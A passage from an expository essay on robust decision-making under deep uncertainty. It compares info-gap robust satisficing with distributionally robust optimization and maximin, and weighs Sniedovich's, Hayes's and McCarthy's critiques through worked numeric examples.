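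The proof by Wang and colleagues uses the fact that the two methods have the same constraint. Distributionally robust optimization can be rewritten as minimizing τ + *k* · *r*, subject to Long and colleagues' inequality. B's cost of 17 + 20*r* has this form, with a target of 17 and a fragility of 20. In robust satisficing, the user fixes τ and the model minimizes *k*. In distributionally robust optimization, both are variables in the minimization, and the radius *r* is the weight on fragility relative to the target.

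The stocking problem shows that the two methods can behave differently in use even when their families of solutions match. If the retailer uses distributionally robust optimization with the Wasserstein distance, it should order nothing at any radius below 50 and stock every shop fully at any radius above 50. At exactly 50, all equal orders from 0 to 10 units per shop are tied for best. These include the order of 2 units per shop, which therefore belongs to both families. A retailer that started from a target of 20 would find this order directly, but one that tried radii of 40 and 60 would miss it.

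Kurtz and van Parys prove a similar result for problems that are convex in the decision and concave in the uncertain quantity, and call satisficing models of this kind "robust formulations in disguise". *From Optimization to Satisficing* (2026) establishes an equivalence for a seller designing a sales mechanism, but notes that it is hard to calculate which target matches a given radius. In problems that meet these conditions, the older method can produce any decision that robust satisficing can, so the advantage of robust satisficing has to come from the target being easier to choose well than the radius. Wang and colleagues found in experiments that performance can still differ, depending on how the user sets the parameter.

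Both methods can also fail to give a useful answer. In Kurtz and van Parys's hub example, a customer's frustration grows with the square of the distance to the hub. If customers may live arbitrarily far away, shifting a tiny amount of probability to a very distant customer barely changes the distribution but can raise the expected frustration by any amount. No finite *k* can compensate for this, so every location has infinite fragility.

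### Robust satisficing with a regression

Besides past sales, a retailer usually has other information about next week, such as the season, the weather forecast or its own planned promotions. Sim and colleagues (2025) use such side information to build a better estimated distribution. Their 2023 preprint describes the method in four steps: predict, optimize, satisfice and fortify.

The analyst first fits a linear regression to past data, makes a prediction with it, and adds each of the regression's past errors to that prediction to estimate a distribution. If the regression predicts a demand of 100 and its past errors were −10, 0 and +5, the estimated distribution gives equal chances to 90, 100 and 105. Next, the analyst finds the highest expected reward achievable under this distribution and sets a target at or below it. Long and colleagues' model then finds K, the smallest fragility at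 which a decision can achieve the target.

This leaves out the possibility that the regression itself is wrong, which would shift all three values together. Sim and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that predicting ten quantities from two pieces of side information requires at least 1,090 records, which is more than 20 years of weekly data.

The last step therefore protects the decision against errors in the regression's coefficients. The user sets a second, less ambitious "guarding target", and the model looks for the decision with the smallest θ for which

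guarding target − expected reward under P ≤ K · (distance(P, P̂_w) + θ · error in coefficients)

for every distribution P and every possible set of coefficients *w*. P̂_w is the distribution that the analyst would have estimated with those coefficients. A small θ means that errors in the regression add little to the possible shortfall.

If the guarding target equals the original one, this step can only choose among the decisions that were already the least fragile. Lowering the guarding target gives the model more decisions to choose from, while keeping their estimated fragility no higher than K. If θ is zero, the fragility stays at or below K whichever coefficients are correct, but the decision may still miss the guarding target. To get the extra protection, the user also has to choose two targets instead of one.

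### Robust satisficing around a black-box forecast

Many companies now rely on neural networks that forecast a single number without a margin of error. Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026) adapt robust satisficing to such forecasts in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*. They use conformal prediction, a statistical method that tests a trained predictor on cases held back from training and scores each error. The score might be the size of the error divided by the usual error for the product being forecast, or it might count underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

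Their model selects the action with the smallest *k* for which

cost of *a* if the outcome is *d* ≤ τ + *k* · score(*d*, forecast), for every possible outcome *d*.

The fragility here limits the actual cost, whereas Long and colleagues limit the expected cost. If the score is also a valid way to measure Wasserstein distance, the inequality is the same as theirs with the forecast as the only record. The held-back cases then connect the fragility to the forecaster's past performance. If an action has a target of 50 and a fragility of 3, and the threshold score for 90 percent reliability is 2, its cost will be at most 50 + 3 × 2 = 56 with a probability of at least 90 percent, assuming that new cases resemble the held-back ones. Zhao and colleagues use the same scores to translate a target into a level of reliability, under convexity conditions much like those for the Wasserstein result.

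Zhao and colleagues use a small example to show why it matters where the analyst centers the model. A decision-maker chooses a number *x*, and the cost is *x*²/2 − *dx*, so the best choice is *x* = *d*, where *d* is the outcome. The two past outcomes are 1 and −1, and the current forecast is 1. A distributionally robust method centered on the past outcomes selects 0 at every radius, because they average to zero. The conformal model uses the forecast, which makes 1 the best choice, at a cost of −0.5. With a target of −0.375, which gives up a quarter of that gain, the model selects 0.5. That choice has a fragility of 0.5, so each unit of forecast error can add at most 0.5 to the cost. If the outcome is −1, choosing 0.5 results in a cost of 0.625, compared with 0 for choosing 0.

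## Is info-gap robustness only a local form of maximin?

In the 2006 edition of his book, Ben-Haim called info-gap theory "radically different from all current theories of decision under uncertainty". Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, argued that it is neither new nor suited to severe uncertainty. He charged that info-gap robustness is a special case of maximin, the worst-case rule, and that it examines only the neighborhood of an estimate that its users admit is poor. He was still making both charges in 2022. The first mostly concerns the theory's originality, since an old rule may still be a good one, but the second concerns whether anyone should use the theory.

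### Rewriting info-gap as maximin

The statistician Abraham Wald developed maximin in the 1940s for decisions without probabilities. Sniedovich illustrates it with sealed envelopes. One envelope contains 10, 20, 300 or 786 dollars, and another contains 201 or 202 dollars. Maximin selects the second because its worst case is 201 dollars, compared with 10 for the first, even though the first envelope's possible amounts have a higher average of 279 dollars.

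In the general model, the decision-maker chooses a decision *d*, and an imaginary opponent called Nature then chooses the state *s* that gives the lowest payoff *f*(*d*, *s*). The payoff function can take any form, and the states available to Nature can depend on *d*. Sniedovich (2008), in *Anatomy of a Misguided Maximin/Minimax Formulation of Info-Gap's Robustness Model*, uses both freedoms to rewrite info-gap theory:

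1. The decision-maker chooses an action *a* and a horizon α together, so *d* is the pair (*a*, α).
2. Nature chooses a value *u* from U(α), the set of possibilities at that horizon.
3. The payoff is α if R(*a*, *u*) meets the target *r*, and minus infinity if it doesn't.

In the earlier example, action A has a proxy value of 100 and an error weight of 20, action B has a proxy value of 80 and an error weight of 5, and the target is 50. The pair (A, 2.5) has a payoff of 2.5, because A reaches 50 everywhere in that set. The pair (A, 2.6) has a payoff of minus infinity, because A's worst case there is 48. B's largest safe horizon is 6, so the best pair is (B, 6), which gives the same action and score as info-gap theory.

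Ben-Haim used to argue that info-gap analysis couldn't be maximin because it has no overall worst case. But once the decision-maker has chosen the horizon of uncertainty, α, the worst case only has to be found within a single set. In *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory*, a page on his website, Sniedovich adds that all that matters here is whether the result meets the target. After the first miss, a larger horizon can't produce anything worse than another miss.

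Sniedovich (2010), in *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory*, also equates info-gap robustness with the stability radius, a concept that dates from about the early 1960s and became popular in control theory in the 1980s. The stability radius is how far a parameter can move from its nominal value, in the worst direction, before the system becomes unstable. If "stable" means "meets the target", this distance is the info-gap robustness. The beam's robustness of 1,500 newtons per metre is therefore a stability radius, provided that the info-gap sets count as balls around the estimate whatever their shape.

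Optimization researchers sometimes use "stability radius" more narrowly. *A unified approach to inverse robust optimization problems* (2021) defines it as the largest deviation at which a chosen solution remains optimal or nearly so. By that definition A's radius is only 0.8, because B could turn out better beyond that horizon, even though A is sure to reach 50 up to a horizon of 2.5. The paper also defines a "resilience radius", which requires only that some decision remain acceptable throughout the ball and is therefore closer to the greatest robustness any action can achieve.

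*Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds* (2011), which compares three decision methods, gives the related result that, under mild conditions, the info-gap solution also minimizes the worst expected loss over a matching set of probability distributions. Sniedovich proves his own equivalence in a peer-reviewed paper, *A classical decision theoretic perspective on worst-case analysis* (2011).

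The proof is sound, and it undermines the claim that the theory is radically different. But many rules fit the general maximin model. Even expected-utility maximization does, if there is only one possible state of nature and the payoff is the expected utility. Info-gap theory is a less trivial case, because each set contains many values and the worst of them determines whether the action passes. Sniedovich himself doesn't regard the use of maximin as a flaw.

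### Can the two rules choose differently?

Ben-Haim (2010), in *Frequently Asked Questions about info-gap decision theory*, replies that maximin and robust satisficing are different strategies because they don't always lead to the same decision. According to *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, some of the theory's users have told Sniedovich that they consider this document Ben-Haim's answer to him.

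In Ben-Haim's comparison, a maximin decision-maker first estimates the horizon of uncertainty and then selects the action with the best worst case at that horizon. For A and B, this gives:

| Horizon α | Worst case of A | Worst case of B | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 75 | A |
| 1.25 | 75 | 73.75 | A |
| 1.33 | 73.3 | 73.3 | tie |
| 2 | 60 | 70 | B |
| 6 | −20 | 50 | B |

A starts higher but falls faster, so the two curves cross at a horizon of 1.33. Suppose the decision-maker believes that errors may reach a horizon of 2 and needs a result of at least 75. A maximin decision-maker chooses B, because it guarantees 70 at that horizon and A guarantees only 60, though both fall short of 75. A robust satisficer chooses A, because it guarantees 75 up to a horizon of 1.25 and B does so only up to 1. Ben-Haim defends this choice on the grounds that A gives the required result under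 a wider range of conditions. He adds that someone with no idea of the horizon can't use maximin in this form but can still use robust satisficing.

Ben-Haim says the two rules agree when the target is below the crossing point, but that holds only if the estimated horizon is above that point, as in his diagram. With a horizon of 1 and a target of 50, maximin selects A and robust satisficing selects B. If the decision-maker knows that errors can't exceed a horizon of 1, both actions are sure to reach 50, so B's extra robustness protects only against errors that cannot happen, while A guarantees 5 points more.

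Sniedovich answers that Ben-Haim compared info-gap with the wrong maximin model. Wald's model does not require a fixed horizon, and the fixed-horizon version leaves out the target. Sniedovich argues that a difference from this one version does not show that info-gap differs from every maximin model. He gives an example from algebra, where 2*x* − 1 = 0 has the solution ½ and 2*x* − 1 − *x*² = 0 has the solution 1, yet a linear equation is still a special case of the general quadratic, with a coefficient of zero on the squared term.

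Both men are right, because they mean different things by "maximin". Sniedovich means a general model, in which the decision-maker may choose anything, including α. Ben-Haim means a particular rule, which fixes the horizon and maximizes the worst result. Two rules can both be instances of the general model and still lead to different choices between A and B. In *When the Info-Gap Spin Goes Marching in!*, Sniedovich complains that Ben-Haim writes about a "min-max strategy" instead of Wald's model. He considers this evasive, but Ben-Haim's argument is about a strategy. Ben-Haim's 2010 book on economics, which Sniedovich quotes in *The Mobile Maximin Theorem*, describes info-gap theory as related to min-max methods but different from them, which is a much weaker claim than the one in his 2006 book.

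Ben-Haim also concedes that an observer can always describe robust satisficing as maximin by attributing a suitable belief to the decision-maker. Someone who selects A for a target of 75 behaves like a maximin decision-maker who believes the horizon is 1.25. But a person who believes the horizon is 2 can't adopt a different belief just because it makes the worst case acceptable. This is a fair point about the fixed-horizon rule, but it doesn't affect Sniedovich's version, where α is part of the choice and not a belief about the world.

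The fixed-horizon rule is a convenient way to calculate the robust satisficing choice. Sniedovich notes that an analyst can solve the fixed-horizon problem repeatedly to find the largest α at which the best worst case still meets the target. For a target of 50, the search ends in the last row of the table, where B guarantees exactly 50. Ben-Haim agrees that methods developed for one problem often work for the other.

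### Looking only near the estimate

The objection that info-gap robustness is only local is more serious. Suppose that an unknown quantity lies between −100 and 100 and that the best estimate is 0. Let A and B now be two new actions. A meets the target only if the quantity is within 2 of the estimate, which is 2 percent of the range. B fails only if the quantity is between 1 and 1.1, which is 0.05 percent of the range.

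At horizon α, the info-gap set contains every value from −α to α. A first fails just beyond 2 and B just beyond 1, so A's robustness is 2 and B's is 1. Info-gap theory therefore ranks A above B. But B succeeds at every value where A fails, and A does better only between 1 and 1.1.

Shares of a range aren't probabilities, so the example doesn't prove that B is more likely to succeed. A would be more likely to succeed if the true value were almost certain to be very close to the estimate. If the probabilities followed a bell curve centered on 0, for instance, the standard deviation would have to be below about 0.9 for A to be more likely to succeed. But an analyst that confident in the estimate wouldn't really be facing deep uncertainty.

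Sniedovich puts this as a dilemma. If the estimate is good enough to justify looking only at its neighborhood, the uncertainty isn't severe. If the estimate is a wild guess, there is no reason to expect the true value to be nearby. A middle position is that the estimate is poor but nearby values are still more plausible than distant ones. Ben-Haim has trouble taking that position because he insists that an info-gap model implies nothing about how likely any value is.

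The dilemma doesn't arise in some of the engineering problems the theory grew out of. Sniedovich points out that Ben-Haim's 1996 book dealt with cases like thin-walled shells, whose true shape departs slightly from a known design. An engineer has good reason to start from that design and ask how large an imperfection the shell can tolerate. Sniedovich objects that Ben-Haim later applied the same method, unchanged, to severe uncertainty.

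### Do expanding sets answer the objection?

Ben-Haim replies that the analysis isn't local, because the sets usually expand without bound as α grows. He also says the theory doesn't assume the estimate is correct.

The sets expand, but because they are nested, nothing beyond the first failure can change an option's robustness. If A succeeded everywhere beyond 2.1, its robustness would still be 2. Sniedovich proved in 2007 that the greatest robustness stays the same however much the total range grows, as long as the range extends beyond the corresponding set. On a range from −1,000 to 1,000, A would succeed in only 0.2 percent of cases and still have a robustness of 2.

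An analyst can learn more by plotting the whole robustness curve, which shows an action's worst result at every horizon. For the earlier pair of actions, the curve shows how badly each could do far from the estimate, but it doesn't help with the present pair. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, B's worst result drops to 0 just beyond a horizon of 1 and stays there, as it would if B failed at every value beyond that point.

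Sniedovich sometimes overstates how little the analysis covers. He works through a simplified version of Ben-Haim's portfolio problem, in which an investor divides one unit of money between two assets with estimated future values of 16 and 14 per unit and needs a result of at least 10. The most robust choice puts 60 percent in the first asset and has a robustness of about 7.2. Sniedovich objects that a circle with a radius of 7.2 is minute compared with the unlimited plane of possible values, but that is true of any circle. The nearest failure lies where both assets are worth 10, which is 6 below the estimate for the first and 4 below the estimate for the second. Whether that margin is comfortable depends on how large the errors are likely to be, which info-gap theory does not specify.

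Locality is also harmless when failures have a simple pattern. Suppose two beams differ only in the uniform load they can bear. The stronger beam survives every load that the weaker one survives, so nothing beyond the first failure could reverse the ranking. Locality becomes a problem when an action fails in isolated regions, as B does, or when different actions fail in different directions. Sprenger made a similar point in a 2011 paper that Sniedovich quotes in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*. He warned that in nonlinear problems, such as those in climate science, the conditions under which an action is acceptable may form irregular regions, and robustness scores can then mislead.

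It is less clear what should replace the local analysis. Applying Wald's rule to the whole range doesn't help, because A and B both fail somewhere and so have the same worst case. Statisticians face a similar choice. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) contrasts Wald's rule, which in effect puts all the probability on an action's worst state, with a local version that considers only distributions within a set distance of a reference model. The local version is less pessimistic, but it requires someone to choose that distance.

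Sniedovich suggests spreading scenarios across the whole range and counting how many each action survives. With a scenario at every whole number from −100 to 100, A survives 5 of the 201 scenarios and B survives all of them. The count reverses the info-gap ranking but misses B's failure, because no scenario falls between 1 and 1.1. The result depends on where the analyst places the scenarios. Weighting them equally also comes close to treating them as equally likely, an assumption that info-gap theory was meant to avoid. Sniedovich allows unequal weights, but the analyst then needs a reason for choosing them.

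### Does fragility escape the charge?

The fragility model of Long and colleagues is more plausibly global, because its inequality has to hold for every distribution, however far from the estimated one. Whether this changes the ranking depends on the size of the misses.

Suppose the estimated distribution puts all its probability on 0 and the analyst uses the Wasserstein distance. An action's fragility is then its highest overrun per unit of distance from 0. If every miss exceeds the target by 1, A has a fragility of ½, because its nearest misses are at a distance of 2, and B has a fragility of 1. A therefore ranks above B in this model, as it does in info-gap theory. When all misses are the same size, fragility is that size divided by the info-gap robustness, so failures farther out make no difference.

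The ranking reverses if A's overrun is more than twice B's. With an overrun of 10 for A and 1 for B, the fragilities are 5 and 1. Distant outcomes can determine the ranking if the overrun grows faster than the distance. If A's overrun at a value *u* beyond 2 were *u*²/100, its fragility would be 1 on the range from −100 to 100 and 10 on the range from −1,000 to 1,000, but its info-gap robustness would be 2 on both ranges.

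Fragility can therefore depend on distant outcomes that don't affect info-gap robustness, but only if they are bad enough to make up for their distance, which the analyst still measures from the estimate. Neither measure depends on how much of the range an action fails in, so B scores no better for succeeding in 99.95 percent of it.

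## How much depends on the estimate, the error measure and the target?

Users of info-gap theory must choose a best estimate, an error measure and a target, and critics say these choices often determine the result. In *Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory*, Hayes, Barry and colleagues (2013) reviewed the theory's use in ecology and raised four concerns: its local character, its sensitivity to initial estimates, arbitrary choices in the error model, and users' ad hoc judgments of plausibility. They advised ecologists not to adopt the theory by default when uncertainty is severe. Most decision theories depend on their inputs, but the criticism is more awkward for info-gap theory because Ben-Haim offers it to people who know too little to choose probabilities.

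### The error measure

Info-gap theory puts few limits on how an analyst measures error. *Contaminant remediation decision analysis using information gap theory* (2011) notes that the choice depends on the situation and has to satisfy few axioms. *Application of information gap decision theory in practical energy problems* (2019) names seven kinds of error model, including ones that limit an error's size at each moment, its total over time, or its rate of change.

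If every proxy value may be wrong by the same amount, an action's robustness is its proxy value minus the target, V − *r*, as in the first calculation for A and B. The action with the highest proxy value is then the most robust at every target below that value, however many actions there are. Equal errors are the natural assumption for an agent that doesn't know which of its estimates are worse, so a general distrust of its model gives it no reason to stop maximizing.

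Assuming larger errors for larger proxy values may not change the choice either. If each value may be wrong by the same percentage, the robustness is (V − *r*)/V, which at a target of 50 is 0.5 for A and 0.375 for B. A is again more robust at every positive target it can beat. B is more robust only if the ratio of A's error weight to B's is greater than the ratio of A's margin over the target to B's. At a target of 50, the margins are 50 and 30, so A's error weight has to be more than 1.67 times B's.

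| Target *r* | B is more robust if A's weight is more than this many times B's |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 |
| 25 | 1.36 |
| 50 | 1.67 |
| 70 | 3 |
| 75 | 5 |
| 79 | 21 |

The weights of 20 and 5 in the original example differ by a factor of 4, which info-gap theory does not supply. That factor is large enough to favor B at the lower targets but not at 75.

The same condition shows when robust satisficing leads to bounded ambition. Suppose an agent can find an action with any proxy value V, and its target *r* is 50. If the error weight is positive at the target and grows linearly with V, robustness keeps rising with V and the agent should go as high as it can. If the weight is proportional to the square of V, robustness peaks at a proxy value of 100. If it is proportional to the cube, the peak is at 75. In general, a weight proportional to V to the power *p* gives a peak at *r* · *p*/(*p* − 1)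 when *p* is greater than 1, and no peak when *p* is 1 or less.

An agent therefore stops short of the maximum only if its designers assume that error grows quickly enough with proxy value. They may have good grounds for assuming this, such as Maier and colleagues' view that heavy optimization eventually drives true value down. But the case for restraint would then rest on that view, and a maximizer that shared it would lower its estimates for extreme plans and hold back too.

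A mistaken weight can also make a bad plan look safe. The odd plan has a proxy value of 100 and a true value of 10. If the agent gives it a weight of 5 because nothing about it looks unusual, its robustness at a target of 50 is 10, compared with 6 for B. The agent would prefer B only if it gave the odd plan a weight above 8.3.

### The shape of the sets

When several quantities are uncertain, the analyst also has to decide how to combine their errors. Suppose a power company has two plans for the next two days. Plan C runs short if total demand over the two days exceeds the forecast by more than 10 units, and plan D runs short if demand on the first day exceeds the forecast by more than 6 units.

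One error model allows each day's demand to be wrong by up to α. Both days can be wrong by the full α at once, so C has a robustness of 5 and D has a robustness of 6. Another model limits the square root of the sum of the squared errors to α, so a large error on one day means the error on the other must be smaller. This raises C's robustness to about 7.1 and leaves D's at 6. The company should choose D under the first model and C under the second.

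The right choice depends on whether the two errors tend to occur together. Hayes and colleagues report that ecological studies concentrate almost entirely on uncertain parameters and typically ignore dependence between parameters and doubts about the model's structure, which can be just as severe.

Even for a single parameter, the analyst has to choose how its range expands. *Contending with uncertainty in conservation management decisions* (McCarthy, 2014) gives the example of a manager who must decide how long to search a site for an invasive species. The manager has only rough estimates of how quickly a search would find the species and how much extra work a miss would cause. McCarthy, who had published info-gap studies himself, compares a model that adds α to the upper limit of an estimate with one that multiplies the estimate by 1 + α. He calls the choice "largely arbitrary" and shows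 that it affects how long the manager should search.

A simplified case with some of his numbers shows by how much. Suppose the species is certainly present, removing it takes 1 hour, and missing it adds an estimated 7 hours. A search of *x* hours has an estimated probability of e^(−2*x*) of missing it, where the 2 is the detection rate. The expected cost in hours is therefore

*x* + 1 + 7e^(−2*x*).

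On these estimates, the search with the lowest expected total time lasts about 1.3 hours. Now suppose the detection rate could fall as low as 2/(1 + α), and the manager will accept an expected total of up to 6 hours. If the extra work may rise to 7 + α hours, the most robust search lasts about 3.1 hours. If it may rise to 7(1 + α) hours, the most robust search lasts about 3.6 hours. The arbitrary choice between these two models therefore changes the exact figure here, but under either one the manager should search for much longer than the best estimate implies.

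### The best estimate

Moving the best estimate moves the center of every set. Suppose a farmer must choose between two crops. The first gives an adequate harvest if seasonal rainfall is between 300 and 500 millimetres, and the second if it is between 380 and 700. If the forecast is 400, the first crop can withstand an error of 100 millimetres and the second an error of only 20. If the forecast is 480, these figures are reversed. The farmer should plant the first crop if the forecast is below 440 and the second if it is above, since at 440 both can withstand an error of 60.

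Sniedovich points out that an option that is more robust at one estimate need not be more robust at another. In a 2011 report for an Australian risk-analysis center, which Sniedovich quotes in *The CSIRO Report (Keith Hayes, 2011)*, Hayes writes that the theory may fail to identify a best course of action when two equally credible experts disagree about the best estimate, because it provides no way to judge which estimate is more likely. If one forecaster tells the farmer 400 and another 480, the theory recommends a different crop for each. Averaging the forecasts doesn't help, because the two crops tie at 440. Requiring a crop to withstand errors around both forecasts doesn't help either, because each crop then has a robustness of 20.

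Ben-Haim (2010) concedes that changing the best guess usually changes the decision. He replies that the theory doesn't assume the guess is correct, but this doesn't address the objection that the decision depends on which guess is used. The farmer can admit that both forecasts are probably wrong and still has to choose one as a starting point.

"Usually" is also too strong for some problems. With weights of 20 and 5 and a target of 50, B stays ahead of A until B's proxy value falls from 80 to below 62.5. At a target of 75, A is slightly ahead, and raising B's proxy value to just over 81.25 reverses the ranking. When the decision is a quantity, such as hours of searching, almost any change in the estimate changes the answer a little. Analysts can therefore run a more useful test by repeating the calculation from several starting points to see how far the estimate has to move before the choice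 changes.

Hayes's report suggests that if the ranking of two options reverses at a low robustness, current information isn't good enough for a reliable decision, and the analyst should look for more if there is time. But calling a robustness "low" requires some idea of how large errors are likely to be. Hayes remarks that analysts who chose info-gap theory to avoid specifying probabilities may be disappointed to find that they have to specify how plausible different values are. In their 2013 review, Hayes and colleagues went further and considered such judgments incompatible with the theory's core premise, according to passages reproduced in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2008), a page that Sniedovich later updated.

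The same page records a defense by Mark Burgman, who has applied info-gap theory in conservation. He argued that a manager eventually has to accept a particular decision, such as buying a reserve or building a fence, and that the model behind that decision is then the natural starting point for asking how much error the decision can tolerate. This makes the estimate less arbitrary, because the manager is testing a plan against the assumptions that led to it. Sniedovich objects that published conservation studies use the theory to find a robust decision, not to check one already made. An AI agent could use the theory as Burgman describes, to check a plan it has chosen by other means, but info-gap theory would then no longer be its rule for choosing.

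### Who sets the target?

In engineering, the target often comes from outside the analysis. Ben-Haim (2008), in *Robust-Satisficing in Engineering Design*, notes that engineers commonly state requirements as limits that a design must meet, and that they are legally liable when a design fails. He traces this to Hammurabi's code, which punished failed designs severely. In his answers to common questions, Ben-Haim adds that a critical reward may come from fiduciary policy, a statute or stakeholders' demands. A pension fund, for example, can take its target from the fixed payments it owes its members.

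McCarthy doubts that many managers have a threshold below which they are content with any amount of time spent and above which they are equally unhappy with any amount. Most would rather spend 3 hours than 5, and 7 rather than 20. A general-purpose AI agent told to do a task well may also have no such threshold, and its developers would have to choose one without a law or contract that provides it.

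The choice of target can matter a great deal. In *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds*, Troffaes and Gosling consider how many animals customs officers should test in an imported herd of 250. An undetected infection costs 10 million units, and the probability that any one animal is infected is unknown but small. The most robust choice is to test 2 animals if the officers will accept an expected cost of at most 500,000, and 13 if they will accept up to 4 million. With the testing costs in the example, the higher limit raises spending on tests from 1,000 to 144,000.

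Officers who are willing to accept a larger loss take more precautions, because a higher cost limit can still be met at higher infection rates, where extra tests are worth their cost. Testing 2 animals keeps the expected cost within 500,000 for any infection probability up to about 0.0002, while testing 13 keeps it within 4 million up to about 0.0022. The target thus determines how high an infection rate the officers prepare for. Lowering an agent's target may likewise cause it to do more, because it can now guard against larger errors.

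### Targets that are too high or close to a crossing

If no option meets the target on the best estimate, the theory can't rank the options. Suppose the agent needs 110, and on the best estimate A falls short by 10 and B by 30. A maximizer would choose A, but both options have a robustness of zero by the usual convention. In Troffaes and Gosling's version, robustness is undefined for an option that misses the target even when the estimate is exactly right. Fragility can't rank such options either, because it is infinite for all of them.

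An agent could lower its target until some action qualifies, much as Simon's satisficer lowers its aspiration level. The first action to qualify is always the one with the highest proxy value, so as the target falls from 110, A qualifies first, at 100. An agent that stopped there would be maximizing the proxy. To choose B, it would have to keep lowering the target to below 73.3, and it would need a reason to do so after A had already qualified.

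Small changes can also reverse the choice when the target is near a crossing point. At a target of 73, A has a robustness of 1.35 and B has 1.4. At 74, A has 1.3 and B has 1.2. Raising the target by one point therefore switches the agent from B to A, even though someone may have rounded the target to the nearest ten. The switch matters little by the theory's own measure, because the two actions are almost equally robust there. But they are different plans with predicted results 20 points apart, so the choice between them could matter for other reasons.

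Drawing the whole robustness curves before setting a target makes this less of a problem. Someone comparing A and B then only has to decide whether they need more or less than about 73, which may be easier than naming an exact target. Troffaes and Gosling also recommend robustness curves to help people work out how much cost they would accept for protection against error.

Curves are less useful for an agent that acts alone. It has to choose one action, so it needs either a target or a rule for picking a point on the curve. Ben-Haim treats how much robustness is enough as a value judgment that people make while looking at the curves. Each curve also assumes a best estimate and an error measure. The farmer's two forecasts would produce two sets of curves, and plotting both would show the disagreement but wouldn't resolve it.

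### Is this worse than choosing probabilities?

Defenders can also reply that every decision rule needs inputs. Expected-utility maximizers have to choose a probability distribution, and their decisions are often sensitive to it. In the herd example, Troffaes and Gosling find that an analyst who assigns an average infection probability of 0.0016, with a certain spread, should test 10 animals, as should an info-gap analyst with a cost limit of 3 million. A higher average or a higher limit leads to more testing, so the target has much the same effect as the probability estimate it was supposed to replace.

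McCarthy accepts the comparison but draws the opposite conclusion. A probability distribution consists, roughly, of a central value and a description of the uncertainty around it. An info-gap model has the same parts, and the analyst has infinitely many error models to choose from. McCarthy argues that someone who knows too little to choose a distribution also knows too little to choose an error model. He still thinks the method is useful for testing how well a decision stands up to changes around a reasonable estimate, but he objects to the claim that it can handle cases with no basis for choosing probabilities.

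He is right that the inputs are of the same kind, but they needn't be equally hard to obtain. At a target of 50, an agent can prefer B if it is confident that A's estimate is at least twice as error-prone as B's. It doesn't need to know the exact error weights, how large either error could be, or how likely each size of error is. A maximizer would need to know that, on average, A's true value falls short of its estimate by at least 20 points more than B's does. An agent may have evidence about which estimates are less reliable without having evidence about average shortfalls.

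That evidence would probably have to come from the agent's record. If its estimates have been off by about 5 points for familiar plans and about 20 for new kinds of plan, it has reason to use weights in that ratio. That reason is weakest for a plan unlike anything the agent has tried, because past errors may be a poor guide to the next one.

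## What justifies robust satisficing as a norm?

An agent with a best estimate, an error measure and a target still needs a reason to choose the action that meets the target under the largest error. A record of good decisions made with the rule would provide one. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that no such record exists for long-term policy, because most of the consequences are still to come, so they ask whether the rule is plausible in its own right.

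Mogensen and Thorstad examine Robust Decision Making, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation, and set info-gap theory aside. Analysts who use the method simulate many possible futures and look for policies that perform reasonably well across them. In a 2000 study, Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-efficient technology, and a combination of the two across 1,611 sets of assumptions about the economy and the climate. Mogensen and Thorstad interpret the method as favoring the policy that does well enough in the largest share of possibilities. Info-gap theory instead measures the distance from the best estimate to the nearest failure, so only some of their arguments apply to it.

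### The danger of relying on one guess

The philosopher John Broome accepts that the evidence doesn't settle the probabilities of climate damage, but he recommends making a best guess and maximizing expected value. Defenders of robustness object that the best plan on that guess may be terrible on other guesses that the evidence allows equally well. In the earlier example with a good state and a bad state, A had the lower expected cost if the chance of the bad state was 0.1, but twice B's expected cost if it was 0.5. If the evidence allows both probabilities, it seems reckless to choose A because of the first.

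Mogensen and Thorstad extend the objection to rules that use every probability assignment the evidence allows. Philosophers picture these assignments as a committee in which each member holds one of them. One rule permits any plan that at least one member ranks first. Another judges each plan by the lowest expected value that any member gives it. Both rules let one or two members decide even if most of the committee disagrees. A robust plan, by contrast, is acceptable to a large part of the committee.

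"A large part" is hard to define when the committee has infinitely many members. Suppose the evidence allows the yearly chance of a flood to be anything from 1 to 5 percent. A low wall is good enough if the chance is at most 2 percent, and a high wall is worth its cost only if the chance is at least 2 percent. Measured in percentage points, the high wall is acceptable over three quarters of the range. But engineers also describe floods by the average number of years between them, which here runs from 20 to 100. The low wall is acceptable from 50 to 100 years, which is five eighths of that range. The choice of scale therefore determines which wall counts as more robust, even though the evidence is the same.

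An analyst might choose a scale by treating every probability from 1 to 5 percent as equally likely to be correct. Leonard Savage objected that such weights imply a single probability, in this case the average, 3 percent. The analyst could then simply maximize expected utility using that probability, even though deep uncertainty was supposed to rule out having one.

Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that the weights need not be probabilities. Probabilities apply to a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true. According to the philosopher James M. Joyce, incomplete evidence may support no exact probability, and we should then keep the whole range from 1 to 5 percent. If so, no committee member is the correct one, and the share of members who accept a plan is more like a share of the vote and isn't the chance that the plan is acceptable.

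They are not sure how persuasive this is. People may find shares appealing only because they unconsciously treat them as chances. Researchers in the field also tend to call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that correct probabilities exist. The reply also leaves the practical problem of deciding whether to measure the flood range in percentages or in years.

The reply is weaker still when analysts count possible futures rather than probability assignments, as they more commonly do in Robust Decision Making. Exactly one future will happen, so weights on futures look just like probabilities. Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta acknowledged something similar in an early paper on robustness in operations research, published in 1972. They scored an initial decision by the share of acceptable long-run plans it kept open, and noted that this was equivalent to treating the plans as equally likely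 and giving each acceptable one a utility of 1 and the others 0.

Info-gap theory avoids this objection because it doesn't use shares. Ben-Haim denies that the theory assumes equal probabilities, since an info-gap model is consistent with infinitely many distributions and doesn't distinguish between them. The analyst still has to choose a scale, but only to measure distance from the estimate.

However, the committee intuition then gives info-gap theory less support. Mogensen and Thorstad complain that pessimistic rules give extreme members too much power. An info-gap analysis ranks an action solely by its nearest failure, however many other possibilities the action survives. That is why, in an earlier example, an action that failed in 0.05 percent of the range ranked below one that failed in 98 percent of it. Anyone who wants a plan that works in most possibilities would reverse that ranking.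 The intuition is a reason not to trust one guess completely, but it doesn't justify preferring the larger radius.

### Robustness as precaution

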